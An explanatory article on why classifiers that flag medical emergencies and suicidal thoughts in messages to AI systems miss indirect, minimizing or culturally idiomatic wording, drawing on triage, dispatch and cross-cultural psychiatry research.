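# Indirect language from ordinary users and the classifiers meant to catch urgent requests

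## What is a high-stakes input classifier, and what counts as a miss?

A high-stakes input classifier is software that checks whether a message to an AI system needs special handling because the wrong response could lead to serious harm. The usual targets are medical emergencies and suicidal thoughts. General chatbots, health apps, and the messaging services that some charities offer to patients use these classifiers. Messages are fairly easy to classify when people state the problem outright, but people often play a symptom down, use a euphemism, or describe what they notice without knowing that it is dangerous.

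A WhatsApp service for patients and families in India received this message: "The operation date has passed and 9 months have been completed." The message doesn't mention pain or bleeding or sound alarmed, but an attentive nurse would still be concerned because the woman has gone past the date set for her delivery. The service's clinicians classed the message as an emergency.

Noora Health, the non-profit behind the service, answers more than 50,000 medical questions a month and uses software to pick out the urgent ones. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software handled this message in a test. A language model first translated the text into English. It then looked for symptoms, using a list in which clinicians had matched 745 everyday phrasings to 184 medical terms, and for context such as the stage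 of pregnancy. Finally, fixed rules decided whether the symptoms and context together made an emergency. The model correctly noted the third trimester but found no symptom, because the list had no entry for being overdue. With no symptom, no rule applied, and the message passed as routine even though the woman's due date was in her profile.

### From a message to a flag

Noora's rules give a plain yes or no. Many other classifiers compute a score first. Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues (2025), in *CLARITY*, give the recipe for one, the emergency detector of a medical assistant on a national telehealth platform. The detector joins everything that the user and the assistant have written into a single text and turns it into numbers: how often each word occurs, weighted by how rare the word is in general; whether any of a set of critical words appears; and a language model's yes or no on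 whether the condition is critical. It compresses these numbers and feeds them to an ensemble of decision trees, which produces the score. The detector raises a flag when

score(conversation) > *t*

where *t* is a threshold that the designers choose. A lower *t* catches more emergencies and brings more false alarms. CLARITY's designers kept false alarms below 2% of the non-urgent cases, and at that setting the detector caught 49% of the emergencies.

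Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, leans the other way. According to its *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, it would rather offer unneeded help than miss someone who could use it. The two choices don't really conflict, because a user can dismiss a banner in a second, whereas a false emergency in a health service takes up staff time.

In Claude, a flag triggers a banner with helplines for the user's region. Anthropic also shows the banner to people who are worried about someone else, and alongside fiction that centers on suicide. In other systems, a flag changes which model answers. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would go to a slower reasoning model. Later that month, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that tests had begun and that the switch happened message by message (quoted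 by the software developer Simon Willison, 2025).

A flag can also alert people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name a friend or relative in advance. If automated detection finds a serious concern about self-harm, trained reviewers look at the case. If they share the concern, that person gets a short notice without any of the chat's contents. At Noora, the flag goes to a nurse, who can send the patient for immediate in-person care.

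### The main kinds of classifier

The simplest kind is a word list, which reacts when a message contains a listed term. CLARITY uses one to screen for prohibited topics.

A moderation endpoint is a vendor's service that scores text for policy categories. OpenAI's returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, none of which is for medical emergencies such as a stroke. The nearest category for a suicidal user covers speakers who are engaging in self-harm or intend to. Read literally, that excludes someone who only wishes not to exist. The endpoint is also old for the field, and OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) dates the model's release to September 2024.

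Trained guard models learn the category from labeled examples. *OneShield* (2025), for instance, trained its self-harm detector on posts from a Reddit forum about suicide and on logs of people using language models. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) instead attaches a probe, a very small classifier, to the internal activations of the model that is already answering the user. A prompted language model gets no extra training and relies on written instructions that define an emergency, such as the list of danger signs in the prompt for Noora's first system. Symptom checkers, which are older, ask the user fixed questions and then recommend a level of care.

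### Counting hits and misses

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages are truly urgent, and that a classifier has the same rates as CLARITY's emergency detector.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 49 | 51 | 100 |
| Not urgent | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of urgent messages that the classifier flags (49 of 100 in the table, or 49%). The false positive rate is the share of non-urgent messages that it flags (18 of 900, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged messages that are urgent (49 of 67, or 73%, close to the 72% that Shaposhnikov and colleagues report). Precision falls when urgent messages are rarer, even if the classifier stays the same. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the classifier sorts 931 of 1,000 messages correctly but misses 51 of the 100 urgent ones.

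Classifiers differ widely in which of these errors they make. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested three on the same 1,800 simulated messages, half of which described a mental health crisis. OpenAI's moderation endpoint missed 523 of the 900 crises and raised one false alarm. A guard model from NVIDIA missed 217 and raised 220 false alarms. The prompted filter from Verily, the health company where most of the researchers work, missed 9 and raised 7 false alarms.

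The crises included abuse, neglect and psychosis, for which OpenAI's endpoint has no category, so a good part of its 523 misses were crises it wasn't built to detect. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk explicitly, so Verily's near-perfect score mostly reflects how well it detects direct language.

Every cell of such a table also depends on someone's judgment of what is urgent. Two Noora clinicians independently labeled each test message with access to the patient's profile, and they agreed on 83%. The senior clinician's label decided the rest, so some of the "misses" may be messages in which one of the two clinicians saw no emergency. By the clinicians' labels, 38% of the software's flags in the test were wrong, while nurses using it in daily work marked only 17.8% of flags as needless. The two sets of messages were different, and Jagga and colleagues trust the clinicians' labels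 more because nurses label under time pressure. But the gap is wide enough that an error rate means little without knowing who labeled the messages.

A yes-or-no answer may be too coarse for suicidal thoughts. Clinicians distinguish passive suicidal ideation, which is wishing to be dead or not to exist ("I wish I wasn't here"), from active ideation, which is thinking of ending one's life. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond the Flag* that passive ideation calls for direct engagement, a safety plan and scheduled follow-up, whereas someone who is considering a method needs prompt evaluation. A moderation endpoint is designed to flag content that falls under a policy, not to grade clinical severity, so the system can respond at the wrong level even when the classifier flags the message.

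### Indirect language and the people who use it

Indirect language is wording that leaves the reader to infer the urgent fact. Euphemism replaces a blunt word with a milder phrase, as in "I don't want to be around any more." Minimization presents a symptom or feeling as less serious than it is, as in "just some pressure in my chest, probably lunch." An idiom of distress is a culturally shared way of expressing suffering that may name neither an illness nor an emotion, such as telling a doctor that one is "thinking too much." Lay description uses everyday words for a medical problem. Noora's list includes the Hindi word *jhatkay*, roughly "jerks", which patients use for a seizure.

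*SIM-UT* (2026), a method for testing triage chatbots with simulated users, ranks minimization as the most critical way users stray from the expected path. People minimize because they are frightened, can't afford the care or don't want to lose a day's work. *SIM-UT* also cites earlier research in which people disclosed more to a machine than to a person, with less fear of judgment. Users may well tell a chatbot things they would not tell a receptionist, so it isn't safe to assume that all users are equally guarded.

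A benign user is someone who is not trying to deceive the system or get around it. By contrast, somebody who wants dangerous instructions and says they are for a school presentation is choosing words to defeat the filter, and will probably choose new ones if the first attempt fails. The benign user's wording comes from fear, shame, habit or not knowing the medical term, and there is a decent chance that this person will answer a direct question directly. Minimization comes closest to deception, since *SIM-UT* describes users who hope for a less urgent verdict, but a user who blames lunch for the pressure in their chest has still reported the symptom.

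### Unrecognized and missing information

The message about the operation date contained the urgent fact, but the software failed to recognize it. A miss can also happen at a later step. Another message to Noora reported that a pregnant woman had a blood pressure of 167. The software correctly extracted severe hypertension but raised no flag, because the relevant rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk patients.

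*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" If the user goes on to report weakness on one side of the body, this is an emergency. If the user skipped a meal and felt better soon afterwards, brief self-care advice may be enough. Even a skilled reader can't tell which from the message alone, so the right response is to ask, with a short safety precaution in the meantime. Language models are not good at this. Hua and colleagues gave 11 of them a brief instruction to be safe and action-oriented, and in the cases where asking was the correct step, only 33.5% of the replies kept to asking.

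The distinction matters because a better classifier can recover only unrecognized information. If the information is missing, some part of the system must ask the user for it. Noora's nurses learn to ask for missing context, but its software does not ask for it.

Researchers have been auditing symptom checkers for over a decade. Those audits are relevant to input classifiers because both tools involve triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care, based on the user's own account. An auditor typically uses vignettes, which are written test cases describing a patient, each with an agreed correct answer. The auditor then counts under-triage, which is advice less urgent than the case requires, and over-triage, which is advice more urgent than it requires. Under-triage of an emergency corresponds to a missed flag, and over-triage to a false positive. But a symptom checker asks questions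 and gives advice, so its errors reach the user directly, while a classifier only flags. Vignettes are also usually complete from the start, so these audits reveal little about what happens when a frightened person leaves out the important part.

A classifier can use only what its designers let it read, and designers set different limits. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) notes that a request can look ordinary alone but mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress. ChatGPT now keeps short "safety summaries" of such signs for use in later chats. A fact from last week's chat does not count as missing here, because the user did state it.

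### When the classifier misses and the system does not

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Ash, a mental health chatbot. A user had explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colors for the level of risk. Later the user wrote only in the code. Ash's classifier, which monitors the user's text, did not flag these messages. The conversational model, a separate component, interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources.

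That was a miss by the classifier but not a failure of the whole system, and such misses were not rare. The researchers, most of them at the company that makes Ash, sampled 20,000 real conversations and used another language model to look for possible suicide or self-harm risk, which flagged 800. The classifier had already caught 456 of these, and psychologists who read the rest confirmed real risk in 80. The conversational model had still offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80. The other three, all involving self-harm without suicidal intent, count as failures of the whole system.

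Even if all 456 of the classifier's own detections were correct, its recall within this group was at most about 85%. The system as a whole did far better. The main weakness of the estimate is that a language model had to flag the risk before any psychologist saw the conversation. As a check, psychologists also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had classified them. They found six with real risk, and the model had offered resources in all six. This is reassuring, but six is a small sample. All the conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data for research.

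Claude has the same division, since the crisis banner comes from a separate detection system and Anthropic tests the model's own replies in separate evaluations. But a good reply can't fully make up for a missed flag. In ChatGPT's trusted contact scheme, reviewers see a case only after automated detection has picked it out, so when detection fails, the user may get a good reply but the trusted contact isn't notified. A correct flag doesn't help by itself either. When a developer requests scores from OpenAI's moderation model along with a reply, the chatbot replies as usual, and the flag has no effect unless the developer has written code that acts on it.

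## How do people describe emergencies in their own words?

Most research on how people describe emergencies comes from ambulance calls and hospital interviews, not from chatbots. A big advantage of this older evidence is that researchers can later learn from hospital records what was wrong with the patient. They can then check whether the person mentioned the urgent fact and it went unrecognized, or whether it never came up.

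### Heart attacks

People having a heart attack usually feel something in the chest, but they don't always call it pain. According to the *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, a joint document of European and American cardiology societies, patients describe pressure, tightness or squeezing, so "chest discomfort" may be the better term. Some have no chest symptoms and report only breathlessness, nausea or palpitations. Symptom severity isn't associated with the diagnosis, so a message that calls the feeling mild is no less worrying.

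Researchers interviewed 2,009 women and 976 men aged 18 to 55 who had been hospitalized for a heart attack at 103 US hospitals. Most reported chest pain (87.0% of women and 89.5% of men), but the researchers counted pressure, tightness and discomfort as chest pain, so these figures don't show how many people would have typed the word "pain". Women more often attributed their symptoms to stress or anxiety (20.9%, against 11.8% of men), while men more often attributed them to a muscle problem. Before the hospital stay, 29.5% of the women and 22.1% of the men had sought care for similar symptoms, and 53% of those women and 37% of those men recalled that the clinician had not suspected a heart problem. All the patients knew their diagnosis when they were interviewed, which may have affected their memories.

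*Nuances in the Evaluation of Chest Pain in Women* reports that among stable outpatients with suspected heart disease, 52.5% of women and 46.2% of men spoke of crushing, pressure, squeezing or tightness. This suggests that women don't describe heart trouble more vaguely than men. However, women are more likely to name something else as the main problem, such as unusual fatigue or indigestion, and may mention the chest second or only when asked.

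Smaller interview studies record patients' actual words. The women in *Symptom recognition and treatment-seeking behaviors in women experiencing acute coronary syndrome* described a rock on the chest or a fist squeezing the heart. In *Symptom Denial and Cultural Constraints*, a set of interviews with heart attack patients in China, one patient felt the heart being squeezed for days and thought it was indigestion. Another blamed hunger and kept working. A third suspected a pulled muscle and tried massage.

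A message to a chatbot in the first patient's words would have included the urgent fact, but a question about indigestion tablets would have left it out.

People having an emergency often send no message at all. *Treatment-Seeking Delay Among Hispanic and Non-Hispanic Women with Acute Myocardial Infarction* covers 43 women, of whom about 84% had chest pain but only 35% called their symptoms severe or intolerable. More than 70% said they had put off seeking care because the symptoms weren't severe enough to match their idea of a heart attack. *Behavioral delays in seeking care among post-acute myocardial infarction women* summarizes other interviews, in which women thought of heart disease as a male problem. Call-takers had nothing to interpret during those hours or days, although someone who is waiting to see what happens might well ask a chatbot in the meantime.

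In *Hypothetical interventions on emergency ambulance and prehospital acetylsalicylic acid administration*, Møller, Rytgaard and colleagues (2022) traced 5,418 calls to Copenhagen's emergency number and its medical helpline about patients who were diagnosed with a heart attack in hospital within 24 hours. In 24% of the calls, the call-taker recorded a main symptom other than chest pain. Emergency ambulances went to 90% of the patients with recorded chest pain and to 40% of the others.

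The call-taker chose a single code for each call, so a caller who mentioned breathlessness first and chest pressure second could have ended up in the group without chest pain. The data don't distinguish these calls from calls in which the caller never mentioned the chest.

Møller and colleagues also did not find that sending an emergency ambulance to every patient without recorded chest pain would have improved survival, but aspirin did seem to matter. Among the patients without recorded chest pain who got an ambulance and could safely take aspirin, they estimated that giving it to everyone would have cut deaths within 30 days from 12.8% to 7.4%. The estimate comes from observational data and ignores the harm aspirin could do to people who turn out not to be having a heart attack. Still, it suggests that a fast response helps less if nobody suspects a heart problem.

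### Cardiac arrest and the word "breathing"

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping and the person loses consciousness. A dispatcher who recognizes the arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions until the ambulance arrives. The main obstacle to recognizing it is agonal breathing, the ineffective gasping that often continues for a while after the heart has stopped. *A survey of factors associated with the successful recognition of agonal breathing* cites studies that found it in as many as 55% of witnessed arrests. Without meaning to play down the emergency, callers describe the gasping in lay terms as sighing, gurgling, moaning or snorting, and they can easily mistake it for a sign of life.

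Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025), in *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, listened to 375 calls in Western Australia that call-takers had treated as cardiac arrests. Ambulance crews confirmed an arrest in 320 of them. The researchers sorted callers' descriptions of the patient's breathing into 23 categories. One category, "labored", included "heavy", "struggling", "trying hard" and "fighting for air".

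| Caller's description | Calls | Confirmed arrests | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead, gone, passed away | 92 | 90 | 98% |
| Not breathing | 265 | 230 | 87% |
| Unsure | 56 | 43 | 77% |
| Shallow, faint, weak | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Yes, breathing | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| Barely, not properly | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Gasping | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Labored, struggling | 9 | 5 | 56% |

A call can appear in more than one row. In 15 of the 32 calls where the caller said the patient was breathing, the caller also said at some point that the patient was not. The shares are high partly because the call-takers had already judged all of these calls to be arrests, presumably because of something else they had heard. Among all emergency calls, a plain "yes, he's breathing" would mean an arrest far less often. But 22 people in this small sample were in cardiac arrest while the caller was saying they were breathing.

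*Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* (Watkins, Jones and colleagues, 2021) included the emergency calls that handlers got wrong. Over one year, 184 patients reached an English hospital after an arrest that had happened before the ambulance arrived. Call handlers had sent an ambulance for cardiac arrest in 134 of these cases, a recall of 72.8%. Only two callers used the term "cardiac arrest" or a synonym, so call handlers relied almost entirely on lay descriptions to recognise an arrest. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* found a recall of 79% across 936 arrests.

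In 79.8% of the recorded arrests, the caller described the patient as unconscious with absent, noisy or ineffective breathing, which should be enough to identify an arrest under the dispatch protocol. In the rest, the caller left out at least one of these signs or described it in words the researchers did not count. Following the protocol perfectly would therefore have raised recall by only about seven percentage points, and the margin of error on that gain includes zero.

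Sending the full response every time a caller used the combination would also have caused more false alarms, because people who have fainted or had a seizure can fit the same description. By the study's counts, about 64% of the calls that handlers dispatched as arrests were arrests, and precision would have fallen to about 19%. Watkins and colleagues therefore advise against adding more terms to the protocol. Perera and colleagues want call-takers to hear a wider range of descriptions in training. This is compatible with that advice, since a trained listener, unlike a list, can weigh a phrase against the rest of the call.

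Callers' wording affected whether handlers recognized a cardiac arrest. The odds of recognition fell by about 70% when the caller said the patient was breathing, and by about as much when the caller reported fluctuating consciousness. The odds were also 60% lower for female patients, which Watkins and colleagues could not explain. Time pressure accounts for some of the misses. Handlers had to pick a code within 60 seconds, and in 12 of the 50 missed arrests they later gave instructions for chest compressions, so they had evidently recognized the arrest by then.

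Asking whether the patient is breathing helps dispatchers recognize cardiac arrest, but the answer can mislead them. Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, reviewed 32 studies and found several in which dispatchers had missed arrests because they never asked about breathing. But in the Swedish data, breathing had come up in 109 of the 115 unrecognized arrests for which the researchers give details. "Is he breathing?" is a yes-or-no question, and a caller who sees the chest move will naturally say yes.

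### A trial of automatic alerts

The closest real-world counterpart to an input classifier in this field is software that analyzes emergency calls. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested one such system in a randomized trial in Copenhagen. Every second, the model estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system randomly either alerted the dispatcher or suppressed the alert.

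Over 16 months the model processed 169,049 calls, including 1,110 for cardiac arrests that happened before the ambulance came. It recognized more of the arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also wrongly flagged far more of the other calls.

| | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Precision | 55.8% | 17.8% |

More than four in five alerts were false, because only 0.7% of the calls involved cardiac arrests and the false positive rate was 2.6%. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognized 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more emergency ambulances, about 28 for each additional arrest.

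The alerts made no clear difference to what dispatchers did. After exclusions, the trial compared 654 confirmed cardiac arrests, all of which the model had detected. Dispatchers recognized 93.1% of arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a gap that could easily be chance. They were no faster with the alert either, even though it typically appeared about 20 seconds before they recognized the arrest.

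Blomberg and colleagues think dispatchers disregarded the alerts, which is plausible when most alerts are false. But the trial also had very little room to show a benefit, because the software mostly recognized emergencies that dispatchers recognized too. Its designers had planned for a difference of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognized 90.5% of these emergencies, compared with 77.5% across all calls.

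*When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) examined the same system's errors. According to a summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), the cardiac arrests that the software missed commonly involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing, or a language barrier.

Newer evidence is limited. Lee and colleagues found 18 studies of AI in emergency call-taking and dispatch from January 2021 to August 2026, and only two were randomized trials. One trial tested risk scores for deciding who should get an ambulance first when there aren't enough ambulances. Dispatchers with the scores put patients in the right order 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% without them, but Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high. Eleven other studies built new models, and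 none tested its model on data from elsewhere.

Typed messages don't need to be transcribed, so they avoid speech recognition errors. In one study in the review, the best of three speech recognizers had a word error rate of 42%. But text also leaves out the sound of the voice, including symptoms such as labored breathing. A woman who called a Danish helpline about severe abdominal pain was audibly struggling to breathe, yet the call-handler suggested two paracetamol and bed rest.

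### Everyday words for medical problems

That call comes from Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017), in *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*. They searched a Copenhagen helpline's records for callers who were not offered a visit or a hospital appointment, phoned for an ambulance within two hours, and then went into hospital. They found 327 such calls among the year's 937,056, or about 0.04%. This is probably an undercount, since it leaves out anyone who waited longer or died without calling again. But some of the 327 may have been fine at first and got worse later.

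The researchers then analyzed recordings of 31 calls about 19 patients. Poor communication was only part of the problem, because 21 of the calls reached an acceptable score on a standard scale. One man phoned three times about his 75-year-old wife's stomach pain, and the third call scored 95%. She turned out to be having a heart attack, but her symptom didn't match the textbook description.

Qing Zeng and Tony Tse, in *Exploring and Developing Consumer Health Vocabularies* (2006), distinguish three kinds of mismatch between lay and professional language. In a lexical mismatch, laypeople and professionals use different words for the same thing, such as *jhatkay* for a seizure in Noora's list. In a semantic mismatch, they use the same word to mean different things. To a caller, "breathing" can mean that the chest moves, while the dispatcher needs to know whether air is getting in. In an explanatory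 mismatch, they have different theories of what is happening, as with the patient who felt a squeezed heart and thought of digestion. A list of synonyms can fix the first kind of mismatch but does little for the other two.

Health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information, affects both how people volunteer symptoms and how they answer questions. Booker, Shaw and colleagues (2018), in *‘Primary care sensitive’ situations that result in an ambulance attendance*, analyzed 48 British emergency calls about less urgent problems. Calls stalled when the call-taker's question required knowledge the caller didn't have, and callers often responded by recounting what they had seen. Such an account may well contain the urgent fact without its medical name, so a reader who looks only for the name will miss it. Call-handlers can confuse callers too. One Danish call-handler recommended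 baking soda and, when the caller asked what that was, gave its chemical name.

How much low health literacy changes the way people report symptoms is less clear. In the data from Møller and colleagues, 38.0% of heart attack patients without recorded chest pain had only basic education, compared with 31.1% of those with recorded chest pain. That fits the idea that less educated patients describe heart attacks in less recognizable terms. But the patients without recorded chest pain were also about six years older and had more lung disease, and either could account for the difference. Schooling is also only a rough measure of health literacy.

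### Why people play a problem down

Gamst-Jensen and colleagues list "talking down symptoms" among the things that made calls difficult. A middle-aged man with severe abdominal pain, who had a gallstone, told the helpline, "maybe I'm just constipated or I have eaten too much." Much minimization is probably an honest but mistaken guess like his.

Others are afraid of being a nuisance. One caller said, "I don't know if it is a problem that can wait." Helpline staff control access to care as well as giving advice, and some make that plain to callers. One told a caller that they would not be believed if they rang back in ten minutes reporting a temperature of 40°C. A caller who gets a reply like that has good reason to sound apologetic the next time, or not to call.

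People with suicidal thoughts have more reasons to be guarded. Many are ashamed of the thoughts. Some fear that whoever they tell will have them hospitalized against their will. Others don't want to burden their family. In the psychologist Thomas Joiner's interpersonal theory of suicide, believing that one is a burden is one of the causes of the wish to die. If Joiner is right, a belief that puts people at risk also discourages them from mentioning these thoughts.

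Politeness adds to all this, even among people with nothing to hide. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in *Politeness* (1987), start from "face", the public self-image that people want to protect in themselves and in each other. A request threatens face because it imposes on the listener and risks a refusal. They express the weight of the threat as

W = D + P + R

where D is the social distance between the two people, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the request is in their culture. As W rises, speakers move from plain statements to apologetic ones, then to hints, and finally to saying nothing. A patient who wakes an unknown nurse at three in the morning to ask for an ambulance faces a high value on all three. The formula is a way of thinking, not something anyone can measure in a phone call, but it does put indirect language and silence on the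 same scale.

Steven Pinker, Martin Nowak and James Lee, in *The logic of indirect speech* (2008), add that speakers often don't know what kind of listener they have. Their example is a driver who wants to bribe a police officer. A veiled offer lets a corrupt officer accept but gives an honest officer too little evidence for an arrest. "I don't want to be around any more" can work the same way. The hint works only if the listener takes it up, and a friend who is ready to listen will ask what it means. If the friend panics, the speaker can claim to have meant the party.

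A chatbot removes some of these pressures, since users don't have to worry about waking anyone. This may be why people disclosed more to machines in the research that *SIM-UT* cites. But users who know that a flagged message can lead to human review or a notice to a relative still have a reason to keep their wording deniable.

### Suicidal thoughts that people never mention

With suicide, a much bigger part of the problem is that people don't mention their thoughts at all. Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Signs*, cite a 2019 meta-analysis by McHugh and colleagues in which 60% of people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts, judging by their medical records or by interviews that asked about such thoughts. Some were presumably concealing them, but others may not have had them yet when a clinician last asked.

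This puts a ceiling on what better reading can do. Overall recall is the share of people who disclose in any form, multiplied by the share of those disclosures that the reader catches:

overall recall = disclosed × caught

If 40% of people in an emergency disclose it and a classifier catches 80% of those disclosures, it finds 32% of the people. Even a perfect classifier would find only 40%, because the other 60% haven't disclosed anything for it to detect.

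The 40% applies to what people told clinicians, though, and people at risk may be more likely to tell someone else. Blum and colleagues also cite research in which more than two-thirds of people who died by suicide had no contact with mental health services in the year before their death. Teenagers often keep suicidal thoughts from their doctors and share them on social media, where their peers see them first. Many people also tell chatbots. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of roughly 1.2 million weekly ChatGPT users who indicate a suicide plan or intent. That figure can include only people whose messages OpenAI recognized, so it doesn't show how many others were too indirect to be detected or never mentioned it.

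Simulated users are a doubtful substitute for the missing data. Bentley and colleagues had language models play ten characters with different levels of suicide risk, some of whom disclosed this directly and others only vaguely. Clinicians who read the conversations gave mixed ratings for realism and for how clearly the characters showed the intended style of disclosure.

People sometimes show signs of suicidal thoughts in their writing before they mention them. Blum and colleagues trained a model on a Dutch forum for 12- to 18-year-olds to predict which users would later write about their own suicidal thoughts or behavior. The model used only earlier posts and replies that didn't mention these. It identified 71% of these users in advance, but only one in ten of the users it flagged went on to write such a post. Flagging users at random would have been right about one time in 25. The earlier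 posts evidently contained some signal, but the predictions drew on a combination of posts and rarely on a single revealing one, so a classifier that reads each message separately would have had little evidence to use.

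## How do culture, language and script change the way urgency is expressed?

A woman in Haiti who tells a nurse that she is "thinking too much" may be worrying about money, or she may be seriously depressed or at risk of suicide. The nurse can't tell which from the phrase alone. "Thinking too much" is an idiom of distress, a term the anthropologist Mark Nichter introduced in 1981 in a study of South India. *Thinking too much* (Kaiser, Haroz and colleagues, 2015) quotes his later definition, which covers how people experience distress as well as how they express it. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, uses a broader term, "cultural concepts of distress", for the ways groups experience, understand and communicate suffering.

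An idiom of distress can be a local name for a diagnosis, but people also use idioms to complain about poverty or protest against injustice, and then there may be no illness to find. Western countries have them too. Some anthropologists count lower back pain in the US as one, because Americans connect the pain, which is real, with overwork and with carrying more than they can bear.

### "Thinking too much" and other idioms

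Kaiser and colleagues reviewed 138 English-language publications that described some version of "thinking too much". Of these, 101 came from Africa or Southeast Asia and only four from the US or Europe. Shona speakers in Zimbabwe call it *kufungisisa*, and DSM-5 lists it under that name, as *“Thinking a Lot” Among the Khwe of South Africa* notes.

The phrase meant different things in different places. In 48 of the publications it mainly referred to a symptom of some wider problem, in 38 to an illness in its own right, and in 27 to the cause of another illness. The thoughts could be about an unfaithful husband, unpaid school fees, a dead relative or a massacre decades earlier. Many people also reported physical effects, most often sleeplessness and headaches.

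Researchers who matched the idiom "thinking too much" to a psychiatric diagnosis usually chose depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Most relied on a general resemblance, but a few had better evidence, such as higher scores on depression and anxiety questionnaires among people who reported thinking too much. In other studies, local people read a description of someone with a psychiatric disorder, called the condition "thinking too much", and said the person had a problem rather than an illness.

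The link to suicide is just as loose. In 14 of the publications, people believed that thinking too much could lead to death, including by suicide, but this belief doesn't show how many people who use the phrase are in danger. *Reflechi twòp--thinking too much*, a study from Haiti's Central Plateau, links the idiom to sadness, severe mental disorder, suicide and social hardship. A classifier would probably raise a great many false alarms if it flagged every use of the phrase, but it would miss some people at risk if it ignored the phrase. The sensible response is to ask what the thoughts are about.

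How serious the complaint sounds also depends on who is listening. Among Vietnamese refugees in the US, admitting to thinking too much was grave because it implied a loss of inner balance. In other communities the phrase carried less stigma than the alternatives, so people could use it fairly freely.

Some idioms are more clearly linked to risk. An *ataque de nervios* ("attack of nerves"), best known among Spanish speakers from the Caribbean, can involve screaming, crying, trembling and shortness of breath, often after a family conflict. In a Puerto Rican survey, Guarnaccia and colleagues (1993) found that people who had experienced an ataque had about six times the odds of suicidal thoughts and eight times the odds of a suicide attempt. But in a later Puerto Rican sample, 71% of people felt better after their first ataque. A message that mentions an ataque is a good reason to ask about suicide,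 though most people who send one will probably not be suicidal.

### Distress in the body

Many idioms refer to the body, and listeners can take them too literally. *Culture, Ageing and the Construction of Pain* describes a study by Keys, Kaiser, Kohrt and colleagues in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. The researchers used focus groups, interviews and 142 observed contacts between patients and clinicians, and identified 17 idioms of distress. More than half of those that came up in consultations were about the head or the heart. The health workers addressed only the physical meaning and didn't ask about the relatives and homes that patients had lost.

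Psychiatrists used to explain such cases by saying that people outside the West tend to "somatize", or express emotional distress as bodily symptoms. In *Cultural Variations in the Clinical Presentation of Depression and Anxiety*, Kirmayer (2001) rejects this explanation because research has found somatization everywhere. But he accepts that bodily symptoms serve as idioms of distress, and that clinicians who don't know a particular idiom may overlook the distress behind it.

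The best-known figures suggest that the symptoms patients volunteer vary more from place to place than the symptoms they report when asked. In *An International Study of the Relation between Somatic Symptoms and Depression*, Simon, VonKorff and colleagues (1999) examined 1,146 primary care patients with major depression in 14 countries. They found that 69% gave only bodily symptoms as the reason for their visit, with a range from 45% at one center to 95% at another. Yet only 11% denied having any psychological symptoms when the researchers asked directly, and that share didn't clearly differ between centers. Patients were also more likely to mention only bodily symptoms at centers where they had no regular doctor, so some of the apparent effect of culture may come from how well people know the listener.

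When a depressed user first writes about headaches and poor sleep, the message a classifier receives often leaves out the depression, but the user will usually mention it if asked directly.

The opposite mistake could be more dangerous. Some of the people in Kaiser and colleagues' review connected "thinking too much" with chest pain, palpitations and shortness of breath, which are also symptoms of a heart attack. A system that has learned to treat such complaints as cultural expressions of worry could miss a medical emergency, much as clinicians did with the women whose heart symptoms they attributed to something else.

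### Differences within a group

Kaiser and colleagues found wide variation within cultures as well as between them, so they warn against reducing all this to a list of what Haitians say, what Cambodians say and what each phrase means. Studies that named a vulnerable group mostly named women, for instance, but one from Ethiopia found "thinking too much" especially common among young men in cities, who had few household duties and plenty of time to brood.

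A word's meaning can shift even for one speaker. In *Dusukasi—The Heart That Cries*, a study of pregnant women and new mothers in rural Mali, the word *hamin* can refer to either a symptom of *dusukasi* ("crying heart") or a separate anxiety condition, depending on the situation and how long the trouble has lasted. Meanings can also differ between cultures. *Expressions of psychological distress in Sierra Leone* repeats the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman's warning that finding the same phenomenon in two places doesn't show that it means the same thing in both, although a translated list of warning phrases assumes it does.

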